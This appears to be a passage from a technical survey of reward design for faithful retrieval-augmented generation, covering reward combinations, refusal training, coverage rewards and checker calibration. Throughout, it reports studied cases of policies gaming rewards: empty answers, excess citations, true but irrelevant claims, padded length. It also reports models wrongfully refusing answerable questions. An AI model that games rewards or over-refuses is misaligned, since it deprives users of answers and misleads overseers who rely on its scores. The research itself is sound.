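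To create training data, Long and colleagues had a model answer each question with three ordinary prompts and three that called for heavy copying. One copying prompt had the model put sentences from the passages in order, another had it also add short links between them, and the third had it revise an answer repeatedly until it contained enough copied text. They filtered the answers for support, copying, relevance and fluency, and an LLM judge ranked those that passed. The best copied answer became the preferred one in DPO. When a reference answer was available, they added the correct conclusion to the preferred answer and wrong conclusions to the other copied answers.

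Training used only 365 questions. On FaithEval, where passages deliberately contradict common knowledge, the trained Llama 3 8B chose the passage's answer 92.8% of the time. The best competing method reached 80.2% after training on 18,000 examples. But 241 of the 365 questions came from FaithEval itself, so the model had practised on similar questions. Results on ConFiQA are better evidence because it was not in the training data. The model scored between 80.9% and 86.8% on three sets of altered passages, ahead of the other methods that had not trained on ConFiQA. Average accuracy on unaltered passages also rose, from 90.3% to 95.7% across three models.

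Copying explains only part of this. When Long and colleagues built the pairs without the copying prompts, accuracy was consistently lower. When they kept those prompts but left out the added conclusions, accuracy often fell close to the untrained model's. The reference answers therefore did much to teach the model to commit to what the passage says.

The two groups also measured different things. Long and colleagues tested whether a model's final choice follows the passage, while Pham and colleagues tested whether the sentences it writes are supported. A model can improve on the first test by relying more on its passages, without paraphrasing them any more accurately. Both groups found that copied text is better supported than text in the model's own words, but they disagree about whether a model should get credit for copying.

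One result from Long and colleagues suggests that copying text from sources doesn't guarantee a faithful answer. When Llama 3.1 8B was prompted to link copied sentences, its answers averaged 82.0 on two support checkers, compared with 70.7 under an ordinary prompt. But an LLM judge that checked for distorted facts and false connections rated the answers with linked copied sentences much lower, at 1,387 against 1,536 for the ordinary prompt, on a chess-style scale where higher is better. Two of the other three models showed the same disagreement. Accurate sentences can still mislead when a model combines them wrongly, and a checker that scores each sentence separately would miss this.

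Exact wording still matters for some text, such as dosages, contract clauses and statutes. Pham and colleagues accept this but say that ordinary faithfulness rewards already produce quotation for those who want it. That seems to overstate what those rewards achieve, since plain GRPO cut answers to 14 words and lost over a third of the reference facts. A system meant to quote would also need to learn which sentences to choose, because copied text can still miss the answer. CoCoLex, a decoding method that favours copying, reached a coverage of 0.99, but its output contained the correct answer to only 17.9% of FaithEval's questions. Long and colleagues' own model had a coverage of 0.84 and gave the correct answer to 37.2%.

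Copying helps least when no passage states the answer. PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, marks whether its experts agreed on each answer from the start or had to negotiate it. The copying-trained Llama 3 8B improved from 75.5% to 86.9% on the agreed questions but only from 48.9% to 51.3% on the negotiated ones, where Llama 3.1 8B got slightly worse. Long and colleagues explain that ambiguous evidence may contain no fragment that settles the question. The model then has to draw the conclusion in its own words.

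## Combining faithfulness with correctness, coverage and refusal

A faithful answer can still repeat a mistake in a passage or leave out part of what the user asked for, and a refusal can count as faithful even when the passages contain the answer. Most systems therefore combine faithfulness with at least one other reward, and how the rewards are combined determines which of these failures are still rewarded.

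### Sum, gate and product

Let $F$ be the share of an answer's sentences that the checker accepts, and $C$ the share of the requested facts that the answer gets right. For the bridge question, those facts are the designer and the date. Three simple rules are

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \tfrac12 F + \tfrac12 C, \qquad R_{\text{gate}} = C\cdot\mathbf{1}[F = 1], \qquad R_{\text{product}} = F\cdot C.$$

The table scores the five bridge answers and a new one that gives only the designer: "Ines Falk designed the bridge."

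| Answer | $F$ | $C$ | Sum | Gate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Own words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly unsupported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Designer only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the sum, a high score on one quality can offset a low score on the other, so the empty answer still gets 0.5. Lowering the weight on faithfulness would lower that score, but it would also reduce the penalty for invented claims.

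The gate and the product both give the empty answer a score of 0, but only the gate ranks the partly unsupported answer below the one that leaves out the date. The gate is also the coarsest rule, because it gives an answer with one unsupported sentence the same score as an answer with ten. If every answer in a GRPO group contains an unsupported sentence, they all score 0 and the policy learns nothing from them.

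None of the three rules distinguishes copying from paraphrase, and all three score a refusal as 0 even when the passages don't contain the answer. Each also needs a reference answer to compute $C$.

### A gate on accuracy

*MedAgent-R1* uses a gate for medical questions. Its agent searches clinical guidelines, drug information and research abstracts, lists claims with citations, and then answers. An entailment model scores each claim against the passages it cites and keeps the best score. If every claim scores above 0.7, the faithfulness reward $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average score. If any claim falls short, it is −0.5. The total is

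$$R = r_{\text{acc}}\cdot\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}},$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of searches that return something close to the query. The last term falls from 0 to −1 as the agent uses up its budget of eight searches. Without it, the agent could retrieve a great deal and attach many citations to each claim in the hope that one of them fits.

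Suppose an agent makes four searches, all of them relevant. With a correct answer and claims averaging 0.9, it earns 1.60. If the answer is correct but one claim scores 0.6, it earns −0.10. A wrong answer with claims averaging 0.9 earns 0.60. The formula is therefore a gate plus a sum, and it ranks a well-cited wrong answer above a correct one with a single doubtful claim. That may suit medicine, where a clinician is supposed to check the reasoning, but a policy could earn the 0.60 by making safe, uninformative claims. There is some evidence that this didn't happen, since the trained agent's sentences contained 2.3 specific medical terms on average, compared with 2.1 for an agent trained on correct answers alone.

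The next table compares versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. A claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or if GPT-5.5 judges that the cited passages don't support it. GPT-5.5 wasn't used to compute any rewards. Completeness measures how much an answer overlaps with the claims that physicians thought a good answer should contain.

| Training | Correct answers | Fabricated claims | Completeness (F1) |
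|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |
| Full reward without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| Full reward without the gate or $r_{\text{faith}}$ | 74.8% | 28.5% | 61.3 |

Training on correct answers alone nearly doubled the share of fabricated claims. The full reward lowered it to 4.7% without reducing accuracy. Physicians checked 300 of the claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of them.

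In the ablation, the ordinary additive term accounts for more of the drop in fabrication than the gate, although the paper emphasizes the gate. Adding $r_{\text{faith}}$ without a gate cut fabrication from 28.5% to 12.8%, and adding the gate cut it by another eight points. No version used the gate alone, so its separate effect is unknown.

### A product with no external judge

Tan and colleagues measure faithfulness without a checker. Their contrastive likelihood reward asks how much less likely the policy would have been to write its answer if one important passage had been missing. Let $S(y \mid D)$ be the log-probability of the answer $y$ given the question and the documents $D$, and let $D^+$ be the documents that annotators marked as supporting the reference answer. The program removes each supporting document in turn and keeps the largest drop:

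$$E(y) = S(y \mid D) - \min_{d \in D^+} S(y \mid D \setminus \{d\})$$

Suppose the policy gives "May 1931" a probability of 0.9 with all three bridge passages and 0.01 without the date passage. If the probability of the rest of the answer stays the same, $E$ is $\ln 90$, or about 4.5. The empty answer is about equally likely with or without the passage, so its $E$ is close to zero. This is an advantage over support checkers, which give that answer the maximum score. But copying probably does even better under this reward than under a checker, because a phrase such as "after winning a public competition" is very unlikely without the passage it came from. Tan and colleagues do not report how much their models copy.

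Two adjustments turn $E$ into a reward for an answer of $T$ tokens:

$$R_{\text{CLR}} = \frac{E(y)\cdot\mathbf{1}[E(y) > \tau]}{\sqrt{T}}$$

The threshold $\tau$ discards small and negative values, which may be noise. Dividing by $\sqrt{T}$ is a compromise between no length correction and dividing by $T$. With no correction, the policy learned to write repetitive answers that ran to the length limit. Dividing by $T$ kept the length fixed and slowed learning. With the square root, answers grew at first and then levelled off. The reward still favors longer answers, since doubling an answer's length at the same contribution per token raises it by 41%.

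The reward can still favour an answer taken faithfully from an erroneous document, so Tan and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1 within each group and multiply it by a correctness reward of 0 or 1. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and so does a correct answer if its score for dependence on the evidence is the lowest in the group. A group of eight correct answers still produces a learning signal, which it would not if the reward were based on correctness alone.

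The table shows results for two models that reason before answering. PRGB is a faithfulness test that replaces facts with placeholders so that a model can't answer from memory. The average covers PRGB and six other question sets.

| Reward | 8B: average | 8B: PRGB | 30B: average | 30B: PRGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 81.6 | 84.7 | 80.3 | 84.5 |
| Correctness | 83.6 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 85.9 |
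| Correctness plus citations | 83.9 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Contrastive likelihood | 83.8 | 88.1 | 85.0 | 89.5 |
| Contrastive likelihood times correctness | 85.0 | 89.4 | 84.9 | 88.9 |

Multiplying the correctness and citation rewards beat adding them by 2.8 and 2.5 points on PRGB. With reasoning switched off, the lead shrank to about one point. During training, accuracy with documents rose while accuracy without them stayed roughly level, so the gain seems to come from better use of the documents rather than from new knowledge.

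The evidence for multiplying rather than adding is mixed. In a direct comparison, the product scored 83.7 on the question sets and the sum 82.7, but the sum was ahead on PRGB, 80.0 to 79.3. In a variant that averaged over the supporting documents instead of taking the largest drop, the sum scored higher on both. A sum gives credit to faithful answers even when they are wrong, which may be why it does better on PRGB, a faithfulness test.

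Because the policy supplies its own score, there is no separate checker whose quirks it could learn to exploit. But the method needs reference answers and documents that annotators have marked as supporting, and few collections outside research have both. It also needs an extra pass through the model for each document removed. Tan and colleagues also omit the KL penalty, because it counteracts a reward for making evidence-based answers more likely.

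### Teaching a model when to refuse

A policy can get a high faithfulness score by refusing to answer, but a policy that never refuses will invent answers when the passages lack them. One way to handle both problems is to label each training question as answerable or unanswerable from its passages, and reward refusals only for the unanswerable ones.

*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) combines rewards for correctness, citation support and refusal in two stages, using a method called Ground-GRPO. The first stage uses 300 answerable questions. A statement containing a reference answer earns 0.5, plus another 0.5 if an entailment model finds that its citations support it, or minus 0.5 if they don't. The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and adds a refusal reward. A response close to the standard refusal earns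 up to 1 on an unanswerable question, and any response that isn't a refusal earns 0.5 on an answerable one.

With these numbers, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing if the passages are more than 40% likely to contain the answer, assuming the policy would then give one correct, well-cited statement. If its answer would be wrong even when the passages contain the right one, the threshold is 67%.

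Results on ExpertQA, whose questions were not in the training data, show what the two stages contribute. All three models reason before answering. Refusal F1 averages how well a model identifies answerable questions and how well it identifies unanswerable ones.

| Model | Stages | Questions answered | Refusal F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | First only | 94.3% | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Second only | 85.1% | 41.7 |
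| Qwen3-4B | Both | 68.5% | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | First only | 99.4% | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Second only | 80.8% | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Both | 52.7% | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | First only | 98.5% | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | Second only | 97.7% | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | Both | 45.5% | 63.8 |

About 31% of these questions were answerable, judging by the score of a model that answered all of them, so every model still answered too many after both stages. Oddly, the first stage helped models learn to refuse even though it included no refusals. Sim and colleagues think that learning everything at once makes the reward too noisy. Another possible reason is that badly formatted responses earn no other reward, so a policy that already has the format right can learn more from the second stage.

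Models that answer without reasoning first were less predictable. On three other question sets, the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B went from answering 1 to 4% of questions to answering all of them. Training these models to imitate about 10,000 answers written with GPT-4 generally taught refusal more reliably than reinforcement learning did.

The opposite failure, refusing too much, is clearer in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models* (Rajapakse and de Rijke, 2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on a weighted sum of rewards. The correctness term, which also counts a refusal as the right answer when the evidence is missing, grows from ±3 to ±7 during training. A smaller term compares the policy's reasoning $r$ with the documents it received, using a reranker's score $\text{Rel}$:

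$$R_{\text{rel}} = \text{Rel}(q, r) - \max_{d \in D} \text{Rel}(q, d)$$

It is positive only if the reasoning looks more relevant to the question than any single document does. Results are averages over four question sets. Distractors are related passages that don't help.

| Measure | Untrained | Without relevance term | With relevance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals, evidence missing | 62.7% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
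| Correct answers, evidence present | 43.1% | 48.5% | 54.4% |
| Correct answers, distractors added | 40.0% | 44.1% | 53.5% |
| Wrongful refusals, evidence present | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |
| Wrongful refusals, distractors added | 17.0% | 46.9% | 36.3% |

Training made the model much better at refusing when it should, but wrongful refusals at least doubled. They were most common on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require reasoning steps that no passage states. With distractors added, even the version with the relevance term refused 85.6% of those questions.

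Rajapakse and de Rijke say the relevance term improves the model's use of evidence. It might also work simply by penalizing refusals, since reasoning that explains why the evidence is missing probably looks less relevant to the question than the passages do. Such a penalty would reduce both kinds of refusal, which is the pattern in the table. Either way, the term doesn't check whether the evidence supports the answer.

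The choice of training questions also matters. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) finds that when answerable questions come from one dataset and unanswerable ones from another, models appear to use signs of the source to decide whether to answer. They can then become very good at either answering or refusing while doing badly at the other. Pairing each question with both a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages gave the best results in most cases. Rajapakse and de Rijke's data is already paired this way, with an unanswerable version of every question, so mismatched sources can't explain their model's wrongful refusals.

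### Rewarding coverage

For long answers, a reward for correctness needs a list of what the answer should contain. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces RioRAG, which builds this list from the retrieved pages and so needs no reference answers. A language model extracts short factual statements, called nuggets, from each page and merges them into a checklist without duplicates. The reward is the share of the checklist that the answer covers, and it decays exponentially once the answer exceeds a set length.

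Suppose the checklist for the bridge question contains the designer, the competition and the opening date. The copied answer covers all three and scores 1. The own-words answer scores 0.67 and the empty answer scores 0. The partly unsupported answer also scores 0.67, because an invented claim lowers the score only if it makes the answer too long.

Faithfulness still improved on RAGChecker, a benchmark whose measures were not used in training. RioRAG scored 58.2, compared with 53.1 for DPO and 45.3 for the untrained model. Perhaps facts from the pages replaced invented ones once length was limited. On LongFact, a set of questions that need long answers, RioRAG recalled 72.8% of key facts, compared with 62.8% for DPO.

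The ablations suggest that both parts of the design matter. Building the checklist from whole pages, without extracting nuggets first, cut recall on LongFact to 37.0%. Replacing the checklist with an overall score from a 32-billion-parameter judge cut it to 54.7%. Without the length decay, answers grew very long while the reward hardly changed, and recall fell to 56.2%, even though longer answers have room for more facts.

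*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) deals with the same problem for a model that answers from memory. A separate program splits each answer into claims and checks them against web searches. If $F$ now stands for the number of supported claims and $T$ for the total, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than the reference model's answer}],$$

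where the terms stand for precision, detail and relevance, and a language model makes the last comparison. Chen and colleagues worried that a reward for precision alone would produce very short answers. Fine-tuning on the most precise of ten sampled answers did have that effect, with the number of supported claims falling from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. Reinforcement learning went differently.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to the original model |
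|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

When precision was the only reward, answers contained more supported claims but did worse with a judge. The $+1$ in the formula may help explain why the answers didn't get shorter. Chen and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also gives one correct claim out of one a score of 0.5 and fifty out of fifty a score of 0.98. The policy instead learned to write true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail made this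 problem worse, even though precision and detail both improved.

The relevance term mostly fixed the problem. The final comparisons used GPT-4o instead of the small Llama model that supplied the reward, which makes that result more credible, but no people checked the answers.

### When the passages are wrong

The hardest conflict between faithfulness and correctness arises when a passage is false. Suppose the date passage contains the misprint 1913, and the true date is 1931. An answer that copies both passages has $F = 1$ and $C = 0.5$. An answer that gives the true date from memory has $F = 0.5$ and $C = 1$. The sum and the product each give the two answers equal scores, but the gate gives the answer with the misprint 0.5 and the answer with the true date 0.

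Training can make a model more likely to repeat false passages. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) altered facts in passages about well-known subjects and trained models to prefer the passage's answer to the true one. On questions about a single fact, Qwen2-7B went from giving the passage's false answer 24.0% of the time to 74.3%, and from giving the true answer 43.3% of the time to 11.6%. Bi and colleagues count this as success because they want models to follow new information that contradicts what the models learned earlier. But the same change makes the system worse for someone whose search returns a false page. The copying-trained models of Long and colleagues raise the same concern, since they also learned to choose a passage's answer over common knowledge.

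It is less clear whether an ordinary faithfulness reward has this effect, because these models were trained on deliberately false passages. The closest evidence comes from *MedAgent-R1*, which tested agents with the retrieved evidence replaced by passages about other questions. Accuracy fell by 17 points for the agent trained with the full reward and by 5 points for the one trained on correct answers alone. The faithful agent clearly depends more on what it retrieves. But the substituted passages were irrelevant rather than false, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would be misled by a plausible error.

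There is also a case for training models to follow their passages more closely. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) finds that models silently override false or harmful statements in a source, that better models do so more, and that post-training causes this behavior. Bi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024, when GPT-4o gave the altered passage's answer 12.1% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Llama 2 7B. Overriding the source helps users who want the true answer, but users who asked what a document says get a corrected version without being told.

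A model can also learn to resist false passages. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces Knowledgeable-R1, which samples some answers from the question alone and others with the passages in the prompt. It then adds the passages to the prompts for the memory-based answers and compares the rewards of all the answers. If a memory-based answer was right and the passages misled the model in the others, training makes that answer more likely even when the passages are present. If a memory-based answer was wrong, its penalty can shrink to as little as a hundredth of the normal size, so that the model doesn't stop using its memory altogether.

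On questions with several altered facts, Knowledgeable-R1 gave the true answer 37.3% of the time. Ordinary GRPO with passages reached 19.7%, and the untrained model scored 8.1% with the passages and 25.8% without them. The paper reports no drop in performance when the passages are accurate. But Knowledgeable-R1's reward depends on matching a reference answer, so the policy gets full credit for a date that matches the reference even if no passage contains it. The gate in *MedAgent-R1* is designed to prevent this.

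## Calibration errors in relevance and support scores

Several rewards described so far compare a score with a fixed threshold. *MedAgent-R1* gives credit for a correct answer only if every claim scores above 0.7, and Pham and colleagues count a sentence as supported if it scores at least 0.5. Using a fixed threshold means assuming that a given score means the same thing wherever it occurs.

A support score is calibrated if about 70% of the claims that score 0.7 really are supported, and likewise at every other value. Researchers usually measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the scores into bins, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of scores in each bin:

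$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{frequency}_b - \text{score}_b\big|$$

A perfect ECE of 0 doesn't make a score useful. If 80% of claims are supported, a checker that returns 0.8 for every claim has an ECE of 0, but a policy can't learn anything from its scores.

### One threshold for two questions

Suppose a reranker scores the three bridge passages against two questions.

| Passage | "Who designed the Ostrey Bridge, and when did it open?" | "How many vehicles use the Ostrey Bridge each day?" |
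|---|---|---|
| Designer passage | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Date passage | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Traffic passage | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.79 |

The scores rank the passages perfectly for both questions. Yet a threshold of 0.6 rejects every passage for the first question and accepts every passage for the second, including two that don't help. The average scores are also misleading, because the second question has the higher average but only one useful passage, while the first has two.

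Training a model only to order documents within each query can produce scores that aren't comparable across queries. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in scores that a language model produced by comparing documents within each query. To find a common scale, they also had the model answer five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it directly answers the query. They then fitted an offset and a scale factor for each query, so that equal scores implied equal chances of a yes to each question.

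The amount of stretching varied about threefold between queries. Putting all the queries on one scale cut the expected calibration error, measured against the model's own yes-or-no answers, from 0.371 to 0.017. It also raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795, without changing the order within each query.

### What comparison within one question removes

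GRPO compares answers to the same question, which removes much of this error. Suppose the score for question $q$ is $s = a_q + b_q u$, where $u$ is relevance on a common scale, $a_q$ is the question's offset and $b_q$ its stretch. Subtracting the group's mean removes $a_q$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes $b_q$:

$$\frac{s_i - \mathrm{mean}(s)}{\mathrm{std}(s)} = \frac{u_i - \mathrm{mean}(u)}{\mathrm{std}(u)}$$

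The cancellation fails if the trainer applies a threshold first. With a threshold of 0.6, every search for the designer and date might receive a reward of 0, and the group would provide no training signal.

GRPO's normalization only partly corrects calibration errors that vary by question when the relevance score is one of several reward terms. It still cancels a constant offset in a question's relevance scores, but not a difference in their scale, so a relevance term with a fixed weight could count three times as much on one question as on another. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so questions with a wide spread of scores get larger updates even when relevance is the only reward.

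Adding up scores over several searches brings back the offset. If useless passages score about 0.7, as they do for the question about vehicles, each extra useless search adds about 0.7 to the agent's total, so the attempt with the most searches can score highest. Scoring passages against the agent's own queries causes a similar problem, because one group then contains many queries, each with its own offset.

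Comparing scores within a group cannot remove errors that differ between its members. For example, a bias towards long or familiar wording, like the one in the video-search system, raises the scores of some answers to a question more than those of others.

### Measuring rerankers directly

In *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers*, Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer (2026) compared rerankers with "decision models", which answer a question with a probability instead of text. They measured calibration on human-judged web passages and computed the F1 of the set of passages scoring at least 0.5. The best threshold is chosen afterwards for each collection.

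| Model | Ranking quality (nDCG@10) | ECE | Kept, of 100 | F1 at 0.5 | F1 at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-Encoder (reranker) | 0.590 | 0.495 | 52 | 0.316 | 0.527 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.594 | 0.257 | 32 | 0.463 | 0.553 |
| Their own 9B reranker | 0.594 | 0.111 | 9 | 0.466 | 0.530 |
| Jev (commercial decision model) | 0.591 | 0.075 | 16 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| Kev-4B (open decision model) | 0.499 | 0.132 | 22 | 0.426 | 0.440 |

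The first four models rank about equally well, but their ECEs differ by a factor of more than six. The Set-Encoder loses 0.21 of F1 purely because 0.5 is the wrong threshold for its scores. A threshold of 0.5 suits Kev-4B's scores, but its ranking is worse, so even its best threshold gives a poor set.

Dinzinger and colleagues trained their own reranker with a yes-or-no loss on each passage in addition to a ranking loss, which probably explains its low ECE. The reranker still kept too few passages, perhaps because its training data contained fifteen irrelevant passages for every relevant one.

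For models that take a question, the question's wording also affects calibration. Jev's ECE tripled to 0.224 when the researchers asked whether a passage was "relevant", loosely defined, instead of whether it answered the query, but its ranking hardly changed. Someone who tunes a prompt on ranking quality could therefore make a reward threshold unreliable without noticing.

*DecisionRank* (2026) reports low calibration error for rerankers trained only on ranking, but it measures confidence that one document should rank above another for the same query. That confidence doesn't measure a query's offset, so it doesn't justify a fixed threshold.

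### Rerankers outside their training domain

A reranker can also misorder passages that differ from its training data. *SciRet* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) applied a small cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO to abstracts of COVID-19 papers. Precision at 5, the share of the first five results that are relevant, fell from 0.600 to 0.404 with 1,000 papers and to 0.368 with 5,000.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test had only 15 questions, and the "relevant" abstracts were the top three results from the retrieval system that the reranker was supposed to improve. With three relevant abstracts per question, precision at 5 cannot exceed 0.600, so reranking could not have raised it.

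In *Decision Models as Rerankers*, Gruber (2026) tested a small MS MARCO reranker of the same kind on benchmarks with independent labels. The reranker raised nDCG@10 from 0.493 to 0.701 on web passages like those it was trained on, and from 0.438 to 0.471 on a mixture of English collections. It lowered the score from 0.137 to 0.121 on the reasoning-heavy BRIGHT searches, and from 0.507 to 0.289 on long German documents, where language and length both contribute to the drop.

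Rerankers do not always cause this harm. Dinzinger and colleagues trained their 9B reranker only on MS MARCO, and it raised nDCG@10 from 0.595 to 0.842 on TREC-COVID, which is built from the same collection of papers as SciRet. Model size seems to matter a good deal, so it is worth checking a small reranker on the target collection before using it as a reward.

### Documents cut short

Many rerankers read only the beginning of a long document. Gruber tested 31 systems on German documents with a median length of 8,390 tokens, in which the answer could appear anywhere. When the documents were cut to 1,024 tokens, all 31 systems ranked them worse than a good embedding model had before reranking. With 8,192 tokens, 23 of the 31 improved significantly on that model's ranking.

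Gruber also placed a sentence that answered the query at different points in a document of about 7,000 tokens. Cohere Rerank 3.5 scored the document 0.85 when the sentence was near the start and 0.02 when it was more than 5,000 tokens in, the same score as without the answer. Used as a reward, this score would penalize a search that found the right document if the answer appeared late in it. A policy could raise its reward by favouring documents with answers near the start, and the comparison within a group would reinforce that preference.

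Some systems also return scores that are too coarse to use as a reward. When asked to choose among 100 passages, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave them only four or five different scores on two benchmarks. GRPO gives searches with tied scores the same advantage, even if they differ in quality.

### How often support checkers are wrong

A support checker can err by rewarding an unsupported claim (a false accept) or penalising a supported one (a false reject). Hobbs and Hinson report the rates of both errors for a commercial decision model on human-labelled datasets. The last column below combines those rates with the number of supported and unsupported claims in each dataset.

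| Dataset | False rejects | False accepts | Unsupported, of all claims | Unsupported, of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth (RAG answers and summaries) | 7.3% | 21.1% | 7.8% | 1.9% |
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 2.6% | 63.2% | 10.2% | 6.9% |
| ExpertQA (specialist questions) | 29.9% | 48.7% | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| LFQA (long answers) | 5.4% | 24.8% | 41.3% | 15.6% |
| FactCheck-GPT (language-model claims) | 21.3% | 16.1% | 76.0% | 39.3% |

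FactCheck-GPT has the lowest false-accept rate but by far the largest share of unsupported claims among those accepted, because three-quarters of its claims are unsupported. A trainer therefore can't judge from the false-accept rate alone how far to trust a reward.

The checker did worst at catching errors in the news summaries, which contain several sentences and are often right except for one detail. It caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while Hobbs and Hinson's combined system, which checks parts of a claim separately, caught 33. The sample is small, but the result supports checking each sentence separately when computing a reward.

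Judges with the same overall accuracy can differ in which error they make more often. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested judges on 2,675 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth. Perplexity's decision model and GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. The decision model missed 31.5% of the answers with unsupported content and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%.

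*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports a similar split on 495 claims. Jev scored 73.3 and the frontier model GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra.

Errors also vary with what the judge has to detect. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Jev missed 20.6% of the answers that conflicted with their source or went beyond it, 49% of the documents that contradicted themselves, and 81% of the reasoning chains with contradictory steps. A judge that is tolerable at checking finished answers may therefore provide poor rewards for reasoning.

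Longer passages make checking harder. The decision model that Hobbs and Hinson tested had a balanced accuracy of 80.2 on documents under 200 words and 74.7 on those of 800 words or more, though the two groups contain different mixtures of datasets. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) concludes that both the presence of evidence and its arrangement in the prompt matter.

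Small checkers are particularly weak on claims that combine several facts. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that a small fine-tuned checker fell well behind larger models when a claim needed several steps of reasoning. Training data can probably narrow the gap. *FactCG* (2025) creates training examples with such claims, and one of its checkers scored 70.1 on AggreFact-CNN, ahead of the six systems with the best overall averages.

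All these rates depend on what the human labels mean. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examined automatic labels that were meant to measure factual correctness but followed a reference text. They often marked true statements as hallucinations when the reference didn't include them, and deleting such statements from the answers cut the false-alarm rate from 52.9% to 23.2%. A faithfulness reward should flag true but unsupported statements, so a trainer who relies on error rates from a correctness benchmark would misjudge the checker.

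### Reward models given long contexts

Preference reward models have the same difficulty with long inputs. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested four language models as judges. Each judge chose the better of two answers to a question, given a context of between under 1,000 and 128,000 tokens. The best judge was right almost every time on questions about a single short document. With 4,000 tokens of context, or about ten 400-token passages, all four had accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing.

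A judge can score below chance without preferring worse answers. The judges often failed to give a verdict in the required format, and these failures counted as errors. A reward model that returns a single number can't fail this way. The preferences treated as correct also came from automatic measures such as word overlap, not from people. But in some cases the judges ignored the context, which is a more serious problem for a faithfulness reward.

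Simply extending a model's context window improved its results on long inputs but worsened them on short ones. Tang, Ji and colleagues instead trained models in two stages. For the first stage, they got reliable labels by having a strong model judge the answers using only the important parts of the context, then padded the context back to full length. The second stage trained the model to give explanations consistent with its verdicts.

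Training raised Qwen3-8B's average score on the benchmark from 31.3 to 43.9, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40.9. But random choices would average 37.5, and the trained model scored only 51.0 on pairs that tested citations, where guessing would score 50. The trained judge would therefore have been a poor reward model for citations in long contexts, though these are 2025 models and newer ones may do better.

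### What happens when the policy changes

Even an accurate error rate describes only the claims it was measured on, and training changes the claims the policy makes. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of supported claims and 10% of unsupported ones, and 20% of the policy's claims are unsupported. Out of 1,000 claims, it accepts 720 of the 800 supported ones and 20 of the 200 unsupported ones, so 2.7% of the accepted claims are unsupported.

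If the share of unsupported claims rises to 60% and half of those pass, the checker accepts 360 supported claims and 300 unsupported ones, so 45% of the claims it accepts are unsupported. The table shows the effect of each change separately.

| Unsupported claims | Share of them accepted | Reward (share of all claims accepted) | Unsupported, of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.74 | 2.7% |
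| 60% | 10% | 0.42 | 14% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.82 | 12% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.66 | 45% |
| 60% | 65% | 0.75 | 52% |

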